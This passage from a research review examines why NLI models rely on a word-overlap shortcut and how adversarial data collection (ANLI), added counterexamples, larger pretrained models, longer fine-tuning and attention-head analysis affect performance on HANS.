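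Disputed labels make the problem worse. If a share δ of all examples has random labels, and δ is larger than ε, no model can learn those examples, so writers keep reporting them as errors. These examples are guaranteed to make up at least a fixed share of the training mixture for up to order δ/ε rounds. NLI has many debatable pairs, such as the one in ANLI whose label depends on whether *some* excludes *all*. Verification removes some of these pairs, but not those on which the verifiers happen to agree.

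Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on 50,000 SNLI pairs, using a network of only 120,000 parameters. They first trained a model and kept only the pairs it labelled correctly, which guaranteed that a perfect solution existed. They then trained a sequence of new models, each time giving more weight to the pairs that earlier models had got wrong, and repeated the whole sequence 50 times. The majority vote's error never reached zero. The more closely the early models' shared errors matched the pattern in the proof, the higher the final error tended to be (a correlation of 0.68, with the match measured at round six). The error rate at round six barely predicted the final one.

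It is debatable how far this applies to ANLI or the twenty-round study. The lower bound describes a worst case, and the simulation reweights a fixed pool of sentences, whereas real writers invent new ones. In practice, people also deploy the latest model rather than a vote among all the models, and the theoretical guarantee is weaker for a single model. The theory also places the guaranteed gains in the first three rounds, but in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues the updated arm was still behind after four rounds.

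The most useful part seems to be the assumption that writers report each kind of error only as often as it occurs, because this is why a small group of errors survives. If someone pays writers specifically for errors in that group, as the linguists did with their bonuses for high-overlap hypotheses, the worst case no longer applies to it. More elaborate schedules help less. Running three sequences of three rounds, taking a vote within each, and then voting on the three results lowers the guaranteed error to order ε³, but the same kind of worst case still keeps it above zero.

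### Rounds without human writers

Since 2025, some researchers have replaced the human adversary with a model, which makes many rounds much cheaper. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for NLI. A Llama 4 model writes hypotheses, and the system keeps those that a RoBERTa-base target gets wrong but three other language models all label as intended. It groups these failures by similarity, and a small network learns which groups to include in the next round of training. The network's reward is the gain on a validation set chosen to measure robustness, minus penalties for forgetting and for using more data.

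The target's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI. The ANLI figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because the much larger RoBERTa-large gets only about 54% on the standard test set after training on all of ANLI. On MNLI, generated examples that the three judges had not checked raised accuracy to 70.0%, which was most of the gain.

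Machine adversaries may also search beyond the kinds of attack they are first trained on. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model learns to edit images so that another model misreads them. Its initial training examples only added objects, but it later found several other kinds of attack. Training on the resulting data improved models that had played no part in the process, one of them by 7.6 points on a separate visual test, and generally helped more than the same kind of training on clean data. However, this task differs from natural language inference, and an attacker that finds many weaknesses may still miss the word-overlap shortcut.

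Kazoom and colleagues list "lexical shortcut failures" among the groups their method might find, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, training on failures reduces the influence of shortcuts. But their benchmarks are SNLI, ANLI, MNLI and FEVER, where complete-overlap counterexamples are too rare to affect the score much. This rarity is also a problem for the reward, because the network would learn to favour overlap failures only if fixing them raised the validation score. The validation set would therefore need enough of those counterexamples. Someone would again have to know about the shortcut beforehand to add them, and a test built from the same templates would no longer be independent.

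## How many counterexamples the training data must contain

ANLI's annotators had to fool a model, which they could do without attacking its overlap shortcut. This may be enough to explain why training on ANLI improves HANS accuracy so little. If so, the ANLI training data contain too few counterexamples to the shortcut, or counterexamples of an unhelpful kind, and adding useful ones should correct a model without any adversary. In experiments that added counterexamples, a few hundred were enough to correct the model on one construction, but the improvement carried over unevenly to others.

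### How writers search for errors

Writers given a premise and a target label wrote hypotheses until one fooled the model or they reached the limit on tries. Nie and colleagues report a median of two tries in the first round and four in the later rounds, so many writers stopped well before the limit. Each task yielded at most one model error, usually the easiest one to think of.

This affects which errors end up in the data. Suppose that attempts of type k make up a share q_k of what writers try, and that each fools the model with probability s_k. If attempts are independent, the share of type k among the collected errors is

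share_k = q_k · s_k / Σ_j (q_j · s_j)

The limit on tries doesn't change this share. If, for example, 2% of attempts rearranged the premise's words and fooled the model 40% of the time, while all other attempts succeeded 15% of the time, rearrangement would supply only 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.147), or about 5%, of the errors, despite its much higher success rate. The number of errors of each kind depends on how often writers try to cause them as well as how often the model makes them.

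One objection is that a writer who noticed that rearrangement worked more than twice as often would use it on the next premise too, and q_k would rise. So if rearrangement stayed rare, either few writers noticed the trick or it didn't work very well. The second is plausible for RoBERTa-large, which rejects most counterexamples once the hypothesis contains an informative new word. Rearrangement is also useless when the target label is entailment, as it was for roughly a third of the pairs.

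### What the ANLI writers wrote

An expert classified a sample of pairs for Nie and colleagues and found that 58% needed outside facts or reasoning and 27% involved numbers. The categories overlap, and none is specific to word order. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) gives a finer breakdown. One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development pairs with 40 types of inference. The linguist used a tag only if a person would need that inference to reach the label, so a passive verb got a syntax tag only if the label depended on it.

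| Share of development pairs with the tag | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facts or plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Word meanings | 16.0% | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| Negation | 5.6% | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| Syntax or word order | 14.5% | 8.0% | 9.3% |

The syntax tag covers changes in word order and in who does what to whom. It applies to an average of 10.5% of the development pairs, or about 340 of 3,200. Some of these pairs are entailments, not counterexamples. For example, "Bill bit John" entails "John got bitten" but not "John bit Bill". In the broader "tricky" category, which includes the syntax tag, about 31% of pairs are entailments. If the same holds for syntax, only about 7% of the development pairs are non-entailments in which syntax helps to decide the label.

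Even that figure depends heavily on who tagged the pairs. For the 2022 version of *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, a second expert tagged 300 of them. The original linguist had used the syntax tag on 33 of these, and the second expert used it on only 12. They agreed on whether it applied to 88.2% of the pairs, so about 35 pairs got the tag from only one of them. That accounts for 35 of their 45 uses of the tag, and the remaining 10 come from about 5 pairs that both tagged. Syntax therefore mattered in about 2% of pairs if both experts must agree, and in about 13% if either one is enough.

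One of the syntax pairs shows what a counterexample looks like in ANLI. The premise says that Kota Ramakrishna Karanth was an Indian lawyer and politician and the elder brother of a novelist. The hypothesis is "Kota Ramakrishna Karanth has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". The model answered "entailment", but the right label is neutral, because the politician in the premise is Karanth himself. Nine of the hypothesis's eleven distinct words occur in the premise, and the two new ones, *has* and *a*, don't indicate the label. The writer had found something close to the overlap shortcut, although the overlap was not complete.

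Williams and colleagues suggest that numerical pairs may have become slightly less common in round two because writers moved on once a model had learned to handle numbers, as the argument for repair predicts. The large drop in round three happened because that round was the first to include fiction. Numbers matter in only 3.5% of the pairs with fiction premises, compared with 39.7% of those with Wikipedia premises. Whether the 39.7% covers all three rounds or only the last, it implies that writers still used numbers in about 40% of the round-three Wikipedia pairs, the same as in round one. Writers given a biography full of dates think of a false date much more readily than they think of swapping a subject and an object.

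### Complete-overlap pairs in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues also counted how many of MNLI's complete-overlap pairs fit each of the two narrower heuristics. The three heuristics are nested, so subtracting each count from the next broader one gives the number of pairs that fit the broader heuristic but not the narrower one.

| The hypothesis is… | Entailments | Non-entailments | Shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
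| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% |
| Another unbroken run of its words | 270 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Any other arrangement of its words | 884 | 189 | 17.6% |
| All complete-overlap pairs | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% |

MNLI has only 14 counterexamples in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but not a grammatical unit. BERT-base does worst on the corresponding HANS items, the subsequence ones, and got 4% of those counterexamples right in the original experiments. It does better on the lexical-overlap items, for which MNLI has 189 counterexamples. The constituent items fit this pattern less well, because BERT-base got 16% of those counterexamples right although MNLI contradicts the constituent heuristic about as rarely as it contradicts the subsequence one.

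A model can handle 133 of the counterexamples by noticing a missing *not*, which leaves only 128. In one of these, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would have a similar shortage, because few people think of pairs like this when asked for a false or unrelated sentence.

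Suppose that a model trains on MNLI and ANLI together, and that ANLI adds e entailments and c non-entailments with complete overlap. For entailments and non-entailments to be equally common at complete overlap, ANLI would have to supply

c − e = 2,158 − 261 = 1,897

This is a net figure, equal to about 1.2% of ANLI's 162,865 training pairs. At that point, though, half of the complete-overlap pairs would still be entailments, compared with only about a third of all pairs. Complete overlap would carry no information about the label only if its entailment share also fell to a third, which requires

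c − 2e = 4,055

Even if ANLI contained no complete-overlap entailments, the counterexamples needed would make up 2.5% of its training pairs, and each such entailment it does contain raises the number needed by two. The later target models were also trained on SNLI and FEVER-NLI, which would shift both thresholds.

There appears to be no published count of ANLI's complete-overlap pairs. Nie and colleagues don't give one, and neither version of *ANLIzing* does. The 2022 version left word overlap out of its tags because a program can measure it easily. ANLI is public, so anyone could use such a program to count the pairs.

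The tags allow a rough estimate for part of the data. If about 7% of the roughly 10,000 verified errors in the training set are non-entailments that depend on syntax, there are about 700 such pairs. At the second expert's lower rate, there are under 300. Not all of these have complete overlap, so the verified errors probably include far fewer than 1,897 counterexamples. But the other 150,000 or so training pairs, most of them failed attempts to fool the model, also contain counterexamples that the model got right. Nobody tagged the inferences in those pairs, so the total could be above or below either threshold.

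### Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs

To test the effect of more counterexamples, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, none identical to a test pair, and added them to MNLI. BERT-base then scored 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The same data helped much less with an older model that ignores word order, which still got only 26% of the lexical-overlap counterexamples right. More data can't fix this, because the model can't represent differences in word order.

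Half of the added pairs were entailments, so the net number of added counterexamples was zero. Entailments still outnumbered non-entailments by 1,897 among the complete-overlap pairs, and their share fell only to 53%. The model can therefore be repaired without meeting the thresholds above. BERT needed enough examples to learn when complete overlap means entailment and when it doesn't, but most complete-overlap pairs could still be entailments.

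BERT may also have memorised the 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues checked this by training five more times, leaving out six templates each time and testing on those six. Accuracy on counterexamples averaged 56% across the held-out templates, compared with 12% without any added pairs, while accuracy on entailments fell from 98% to 73%. The mean of the two classes rose from 55% to 64%, so BERT learned something that applied to new templates, but much of the apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often.

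When the training data lacked both templates for clauses introduced by words such as *unless* and *because*, BERT labeled almost all examples from those templates as non-entailment. It got 100% of the counterexamples right ("Unless the senators ran…" does not entail that they ran) but only 3% of the entailments ("Because the banker ran…" does entail that the banker ran).

BERT learned a new shortcut from some of the added data. When the added passives were all entailed, BERT labelled every passive as an entailment, and when they were all non-entailed, it labelled every passive as a non-entailment. Accuracy on the false inferences from a conjunction fell from 39% to 8% when the added examples of that construction were all entailed.

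A test from outside HANS gives better evidence that the effect of training generalizes. It uses comparatives, a construction that HANS lacks, with different vocabulary and often odd sentences about cats and dogs. On the short pairs, training on the HANS-like data raised BERT's accuracy on counterexamples from 28% to 73%. Its accuracy on entailments stayed at 100%, so a mere change in the default answer can't explain the gain. On the long pairs, accuracy on counterexamples rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues think this is because most HANS sentences are short.

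### Adding a few hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues got a large effect from far fewer pairs. They took a hypothesis from MNLI, used it as a premise, and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labeled non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times for each size. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

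| HANS items | MNLI only | +101 | +405 | +1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| All lexical-overlap counterexamples | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Lexical-overlap entailments | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence counterexamples | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Subsequence entailments | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent counterexamples | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Constituent entailments | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
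| All of HANS | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

Adding 405 counterexamples, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, was enough to teach BERT that swapping a sentence's subject and object can change its meaning, but adding 101 was not. If all 405 had complete overlap, 76% of the complete-overlap pairs in the training data would still have been entailments. Tripling the number to 1,215 made little difference, which suggests that BERT had already learned what it could from this kind of pair.

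The improvement on the rest of HANS is smaller than the counterexample scores suggest, since overall accuracy rose by only five or six points. Averaging accuracy over the two classes distinguishes real gains from a change in the model's default answer. With 1,215 added pairs, this average rises from 62% to 75% on lexical-overlap items, but only from 52% to 54% on subsequence items and from 56% to about 58% on constituent items.

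Within the lexical-overlap items, the repair improved accuracy on counterexamples with some constructions that were not in the added data. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on counterexamples with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases. It fell by 10 to 14 points on the matching entailments, and from 98% to 76% on entailments that take the relative clause itself as the hypothesis. For passives, accuracy rose from 1% to 13% on the counterexamples but fell from 100% to 67% on the entailments, so BERT was worse at passives overall than before.

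Other results from the same study support the earlier suggestion that BERT lacked the knowledge to judge passives. Adding 1,215 pairs with passive hypotheses left accuracy on the passive counterexamples at 1%. But McCoy and colleagues' data included 1,000 passive counterexamples and 1,000 entailed passives, all from two templates, which were enough for a perfect score on the same templates. Learning to judge passives may just take more examples, or more uniform ones.

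The form of a counterexample mattered about as much as the number. Min and colleagues also made pairs that kept MNLI's original premise and swapped the subject and object in its hypothesis. With 1,215 of these pairs in its training data, BERT got 44% of the lexical-overlap counterexamples right, compared with 73% when the unswapped hypothesis served as the premise. MNLI hypotheses usually reword their premises, so the pairs with original premises differ in more than word order, and BERT could presumably learn to predict many of the labels from those other differences. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning random labels gave no reliable improvement.

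### Taking counterexamples away

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) removed non-entailments with high word overlap from MNLI and tested the resulting models on HANS. When such pairs became scarce, pretrained models did almost as badly as models without pretraining. Pretrained models therefore owe much of their success on HANS to generalising from the few counterexamples in MNLI.

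This fits the results from adding data, since in both cases small numbers of counterexamples had large effects. It also makes it less likely that RoBERTa-large's moderate HANS score reflects knowledge of syntax that the model would apply to NLI regardless of its fine-tuning data.

### Short premises and paragraphs

These experiments make it harder to explain ANLI's small effect by a shortage of counterexamples alone. ANLI's verified errors probably include several hundred non-entailments that depend on syntax, about as many as the 405 pairs that changed BERT's behaviour so much. Min and colleagues mixed those 405 pairs into nearly 393,000 others, so dilution isn't a good explanation either. They used BERT-base, whereas RoBERTa-large starts from a much higher HANS score and has less room to improve, but its results after training on WANLI show that it can still improve a lot.

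The length of the premises is a more promising explanation. ANLI premises average 55.6 words and MNLI premises 19.5, according to Williams and colleagues, while hypotheses in both average just over ten. As a crude illustration of how much longer premises could raise accidental overlap, suppose each of ten hypothesis words has the same independent chance of occurring in the premise. If that chance is 60%, all ten words occur in the premise in 0.6% of pairs. If it is 80%, they do so in 10.7%. ANLI may therefore contain many pairs in which complete overlap is accidental.

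The overlap formula also ignores how much of the premise the hypothesis uses. In the pair about the lawyer and the actor, the two sentences have exactly the same words, while in the Karanth pair the hypothesis uses only 9 of the premise's 38 distinct words. A model might respond mainly to two texts being nearly identical, in which case training on a counterexample built from scattered words in a paragraph would do little to change that. The model could become good at working out which brother was the politician, as the Karanth pair requires, and still treat a five-word sentence and its rearrangement as equivalent.

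The results on comparatives support this explanation, since training on short counterexamples helped a great deal with short pairs but very little with long ones. If learning transfers just as badly from long premises to short ones, ANLI could pass both thresholds calculated earlier without improving performance on HANS much. Nobody seems to have tested this, though applying Min and colleagues' swaps to single sentences inside ANLI's paragraphs would be an easy way to do it.

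### Whether balancing can remove a cue

There is a more general objection to fixing models by adding counterexamples, which is that a dataset always has more cues than anyone can balance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set a demanding standard in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task requiring real language understanding, no simple feature should carry information about the label on its own, and that any such correlation is an artefact of how people built the dataset. A standard test for one feature is

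z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative. Their analysis concerns features such as single words, but the same test works for complete overlap. With MNLI's counts, n = 2,419, p̂ = 0.892 and p₀ = 1/3, so z is about 58, where anything above 2 or 3 would normally count as a real correlation. Adding 1,897 counterexamples would reduce it only to 23.

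The test becomes stricter as a dataset grows, because n is in the denominator. With 2,419 complete-overlap pairs, a deviation of two percentage points from p₀ is barely detectable, but with ten times as many it would be obvious. Gardner and colleagues conclude that if writers have any consistent habits, larger datasets will depart further from the standard. This is a problem for the idea that adversarial collection can remove biases in general, since it adds data in every round.

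Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every word would still leave cues in combinations of words, which stronger models can exploit. Balancing those combinations too would eventually remove useful regularities, including common sense and world knowledge, along with the harmful ones. They prefer giving models richer context, letting them decline to answer, and reducing the use of fine-tuning with large datasets.

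McCoy and colleagues' withheld-template results support this on a small scale, since adding passives with only one label replaced one cue with another. Joshi and colleagues trained a model only on label-balanced, high-overlap pairs, and it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, which fits the second part of the argument.

Although it is impossible to remove every cue, it may still be possible to remove a particular one. A model with dozens of small biases but no overlap shortcut would do well on HANS, and the experiments with added data came close to producing such a model for several constructions. The objection is stronger against the claim that enough adversarial rounds would fix any bias than against the narrower claim that ANLI needed more counterexamples of the right kind.

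Balance is also a poor explanation for why some data helped. The HANS-like data corrected BERT's reliance on overlap even though complete overlap still strongly predicted entailment, while the twenty-round study's new data had almost none of the cue but didn't improve HANS accuracy. BERT learned most from pairs that used the same words and construction with both labels, so that neither overlap nor construction predicted the label. Writing such pairs doesn't require balancing the whole dataset, but someone has to decide which constructions to include, and the results on passives suggest that a model can still fail on those left out.

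## What model size, pretraining and longer training change

BERT-base and RoBERTa-large can get very different HANS scores after training on the same MNLI pairs, with the same few counterexamples to the shortcut. The shortcut must therefore depend partly on the model, including what it could do before fine-tuning and how long it trains.

### Why an easy feature wins

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average loss on the training pairs. If two rules fit nearly all of those pairs, the loss is nearly the same for both. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 200 arithmetic examples that two rules fit perfectly. Each example had the inputs y − 2 and y + 2 and the answer y, so the rule could be "add 2 to the first number"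 or "subtract 2 from the second". On test inputs where the rules disagree, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Because both rules fit the examples equally well, the preference must have come from the model and the way the numbers were written.

In MNLI the tie isn't exact, because the data include some counterexamples. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why they have so little influence at first. Suppose that 90% of high-overlap pairs are entailments and that there are only two labels. The cross-entropy loss on a pair is −ln(probability given to the correct label).

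- A model that knows nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is ln 2 = 0.693.
- A model that knows only that overlap is high gives entailment a probability of 0.9, so its average loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325.

The overlap cue alone removes more than half of the loss. The model can also use a harder feature, word order, which is +1 when it supports entailment and −1 when it doesn't. The overlap feature is +1 for all of these pairs. If the model predicts from a weighted sum of features, the training signal on each weight is the average of (y − p) × feature, where y is 1 for entailments and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of entailment.

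| | Signal on the overlap weight | Signal on the word-order weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning (p = 0.5) | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Once the model has learned overlap (p = 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

Word order starts with the stronger training signal, so the model would rely on it over word overlap if both features were equally easy to extract. But a transformer can match words from its first layer, while working out who did what to whom takes several layers. By the time the model can do that for NLI, its use of word overlap has already removed almost two thirds of the training signal for learning to do so.

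High-overlap pairs are also rare. Complete-overlap pairs make up about 0.6% of MNLI, so a remaining loss of 0.325 on each adds only 0.002 to the average loss. A model that got all 261 of McCoy and colleagues' counterexamples wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy. Tu and colleagues count 727, presumably because they match words differently, but that is still under 0.2% of the data.

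The signal for word order never reaches zero, though. In the illustration, each counterexample still has a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for each entailment, so the counterexamples account for 71% of the remaining loss. This suggests that a model should learn them late, and Tu and colleagues observed this in BERT-base. They tracked MNLI non-entailments with at least 80% word overlap across repeated passes through the training data, called *epochs*. Accuracy on development pairs of all kinds levelled off around epoch 5, but accuracy on the high-overlap non-entailments took until around epoch 10. Their training loss took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

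Training more on the neglected pairs also strengthens the signal. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) used simple models, including one that ignores word order, and collected the training examples they forgot. Fine-tuning BERT further on these examples raised its HANS accuracy by 8.4 points, to 70.5%, and slightly lowered its MNLI accuracy. A model can therefore learn more from the counterexamples in MNLI than it does in ordinary training, and this method selects examples without anyone first having to identify the overlap shortcut.

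### HANS accuracy by pretrained model

If a model relies on a feature because it is easy to extract, better pretraining should help by making the harder feature easier to extract. The table gives overall HANS accuracy in percent for four models fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Model | Parameters | *UNMASK* | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | Bhargava and colleagues, own program |
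|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 52.4 | 62.5 | 54.0 | 69 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | – | 71.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 74.5 | 74.1 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | – | 77.1 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large added between 13 and 26 points, depending on the laboratory. Replacing MNLI with ANLI added only 2.5 points for RoBERTa-large, and adding ANLI to MNLI gave no gain. Choosing a different pretrained model also helped more than debiasing a weak one. The best debiasing method in *UNMASK* raised BERT-base to 65.0%, almost ten points below RoBERTa-base without debiasing.

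Pretraining seems to matter more than model size. RoBERTa-base is only slightly larger than BERT-base but scores 9 to 22 points higher, and it roughly matches or beats BERT-large, which has nearly three times as many parameters. RoBERTa-base was pretrained on ten times as much text as either BERT model. Without pretraining, the BERT-base architecture scored 49.9% in Tu and colleagues' experiments, the same as guessing.

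Size doesn't have a steady effect either. Bhargava and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million parameters. With the standard program, accuracy on MNLI rose with size from 64% to 80%, but accuracy on HANS stayed at 50% or 51%. Two ALBERT models with only 11 and 17 million parameters scored 67% and 71% on HANS, so parameter count alone can't explain the HANS scores. The ALBERT models may do well because they reuse the same parameters in every layer.

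Bhargava and colleagues tried three ways of restricting a model to force it to learn more abstract patterns, but none worked. First, they encoded the premise and hypothesis separately, so that the network could not compare their words directly. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 53% on HANS and also fell on MNLI, so the model lost useful comparisons along with the easy ones. Second, they froze the pretrained network and trained only small added layers, called adapters. RoBERTa-large then scored 75.9% on HANS instead of 80.0%, and RoBERTa-base scored 57.2% instead of 73.1%. Third, they removed from BERT's final representation whatever a simple word-based model could predict, which left it at 50.6% on HANS and 56.3% on MNLI.

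The gains from better pretraining are also concentrated in one part of HANS. *UNMASK* gives accuracy on each type of counterexample.

| HANS counterexamples | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa-base mostly no longer treats a rearranged sentence as equivalent to the original, but it still usually predicts that "The senator near the lawyer danced" entails "The lawyer danced".

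### Longer fine-tuning

The most detailed study of size and training time is *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022). They fine-tuned each model six times on MNLI, with different seeds and learning rates, and reported medians after one epoch and after six. They tested only on the lexical-overlap items of HANS, and measured reliance on the shortcut as the gap between accuracy on entailments and accuracy on counterexamples. The last column of the table is the mean of the two accuracies, calculated from their figures. The gap in the last row is recalculated from their two accuracies, which don't match the 4.2 they print.

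| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Entailments | Counterexamples | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 53 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 55 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87 |
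| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 91 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 | 96 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the overlap heuristic early in training and abandon it later. The evidence is convincing for RoBERTa-base, because five more epochs raised its accuracy on the counterexamples from 9.7% to 76.8% with almost no loss on the entailments. It is less convincing for BERT-base, which stopped defaulting to one answer but didn't learn to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The gap between its accuracy on entailments and on counterexamples shrank by 75 points, but its mean accuracy rose only from 50% to 53%. Random guessing would give a gap of zero, so the gap alone overstates what longer training did for BERT-base.

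Size and training time partly substitute for each other. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large led RoBERTa-base by 72 points on the counterexamples, but after six epochs the lead was 16 points. Much of the larger model's advantage is that it improves on the counterexamples in fewer epochs. MNLI accuracy rose by only one or two points over the extra epochs, so it reflects very little of this difference.

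Bandel and colleagues find that model size and longer training have a "consistent and non marginal" effect, whereas they say Tu and colleagues found that these help only marginally. But Tu and colleagues reported gains of 5 to 10 points on HANS from larger models and more pretraining data, although moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large added only 3.0 points.

The two sets of results are closer than they appear, because Tu and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole of HANS. The lexical-overlap counterexamples make up a sixth of HANS, and the lexical-overlap entailments make up another sixth. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base by 15.6 points on the counterexamples and 1.6 on the entailments, which adds (15.6 + 1.6) / 6 = 2.9 points to overall accuracy. For BERT, the same calculation gives 7.5 points, and Tu and colleagues found 8.9. Both teams seem to have found much the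 same improvement, which is large on the counterexamples but small when averaged over all of HANS.

Bandel and colleagues say that RoBERTa-large has practically "solved" the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Joshi and colleagues found that it got only 56.2% of all HANS counterexamples right, so both findings can hold only if the model does badly on the other two types. If it got 92.4% of the lexical-overlap counterexamples right, its average on the other two types would be (3 × 56.2 − 92.4) / 2, or about 38%. The figures come from different laboratories, but *UNMASK*'s results for RoBERTa-base suggest the same pattern.

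This may also help explain why training on ANLI leaves the shortcut in place. If the RoBERTa-large models that writers targeted in its later rounds resembled the one in the table, a writer would rarely have fooled them by swapping the subject and object of a short sentence. The remaining weakness was in sentences where part of the premise forms a false statement by itself, which is less obvious to a writer looking for something to exploit.

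Larger models still rely on word overlap in some tasks. PAWS tests whether two questions mean the same thing, with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six epochs of training on a large set of ordinary question pairs, RoBERTa-large correctly identified 94.8% of the paraphrases in PAWS but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases. Tu and colleagues think this is because PAWS sentences are harder, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. When they trained models directly on examples from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. RoBERTa-large's success on swapped subjects and objects in HANS is therefore partly due to how simple and regular the HANS sentences are.

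To find out why larger models do better, Bandel and colleagues tested them before fine-tuning. They sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa improved on the base versions by 4% and 8% on probable sentences, and by 15% and 33% on improbable ones. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models come out of pretraining better at handling rare patterns, and that this later helps them learn from rare counterexamples. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation, since they didn't test whether changing one ability changes the other.

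### Attention heads that the shortcut and its correction share

A model that improves on HANS may have replaced the shortcut with a different way of solving the task, or kept the shortcut and added corrections. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) examined BERT's internal workings to find out which.

Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, and each head passes information to a word from certain other words. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze its weights, and searched for smaller subnetworks that gave nearly the same predictions. To find them, they trained a mask that switches heads and whole layers of other components on or off. They replaced the output of each switched-off component with its average output. They ran the search with 12 random seeds, once removing half of the components and once removing 70%.

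The subnetworks with half the components came within about three points of the full model on MNLI but differed greatly on HANS. On counterexamples such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't entail that the actor ran, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Different subnetworks did well on different constructions. One got 41.4% of the sentences with swapped subjects and objects right and 18.0% of the *if* sentences, while another got 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI, but nearly all failed on almost every type of counterexample.

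Nine attention heads appeared in all of these subnetworks, including those that failed completely on HANS. Random selection would have produced almost no heads common to all 12 of the smaller subnetworks. This overlap counts against the idea that BERT contained separate networks for the shortcut and for grammar and that training chose between them, because such networks should have had little in common. The same nine heads were already present in subnetworks from just before the model began to improve on HANS. As it improved, the smallest subnetwork that could match it on HANS grew sharply, which suggests that BERT was adding components to the original core.

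Four of the nine heads mainly connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Removing them strengthened the shortcut.

| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Swapped subject and object | Prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
| One core head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
| Three core heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% |

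Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the later components need the output of these heads to correct the shortcut. A model has to find the two occurrences of *lawyer* before it can check whether the lawyer has the same role in both sentences. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' finding that removing overlap information makes high-overlap counterexamples harder. The corrections also seem to be partly separate, which may explain why training on one construction can have no effect on others.

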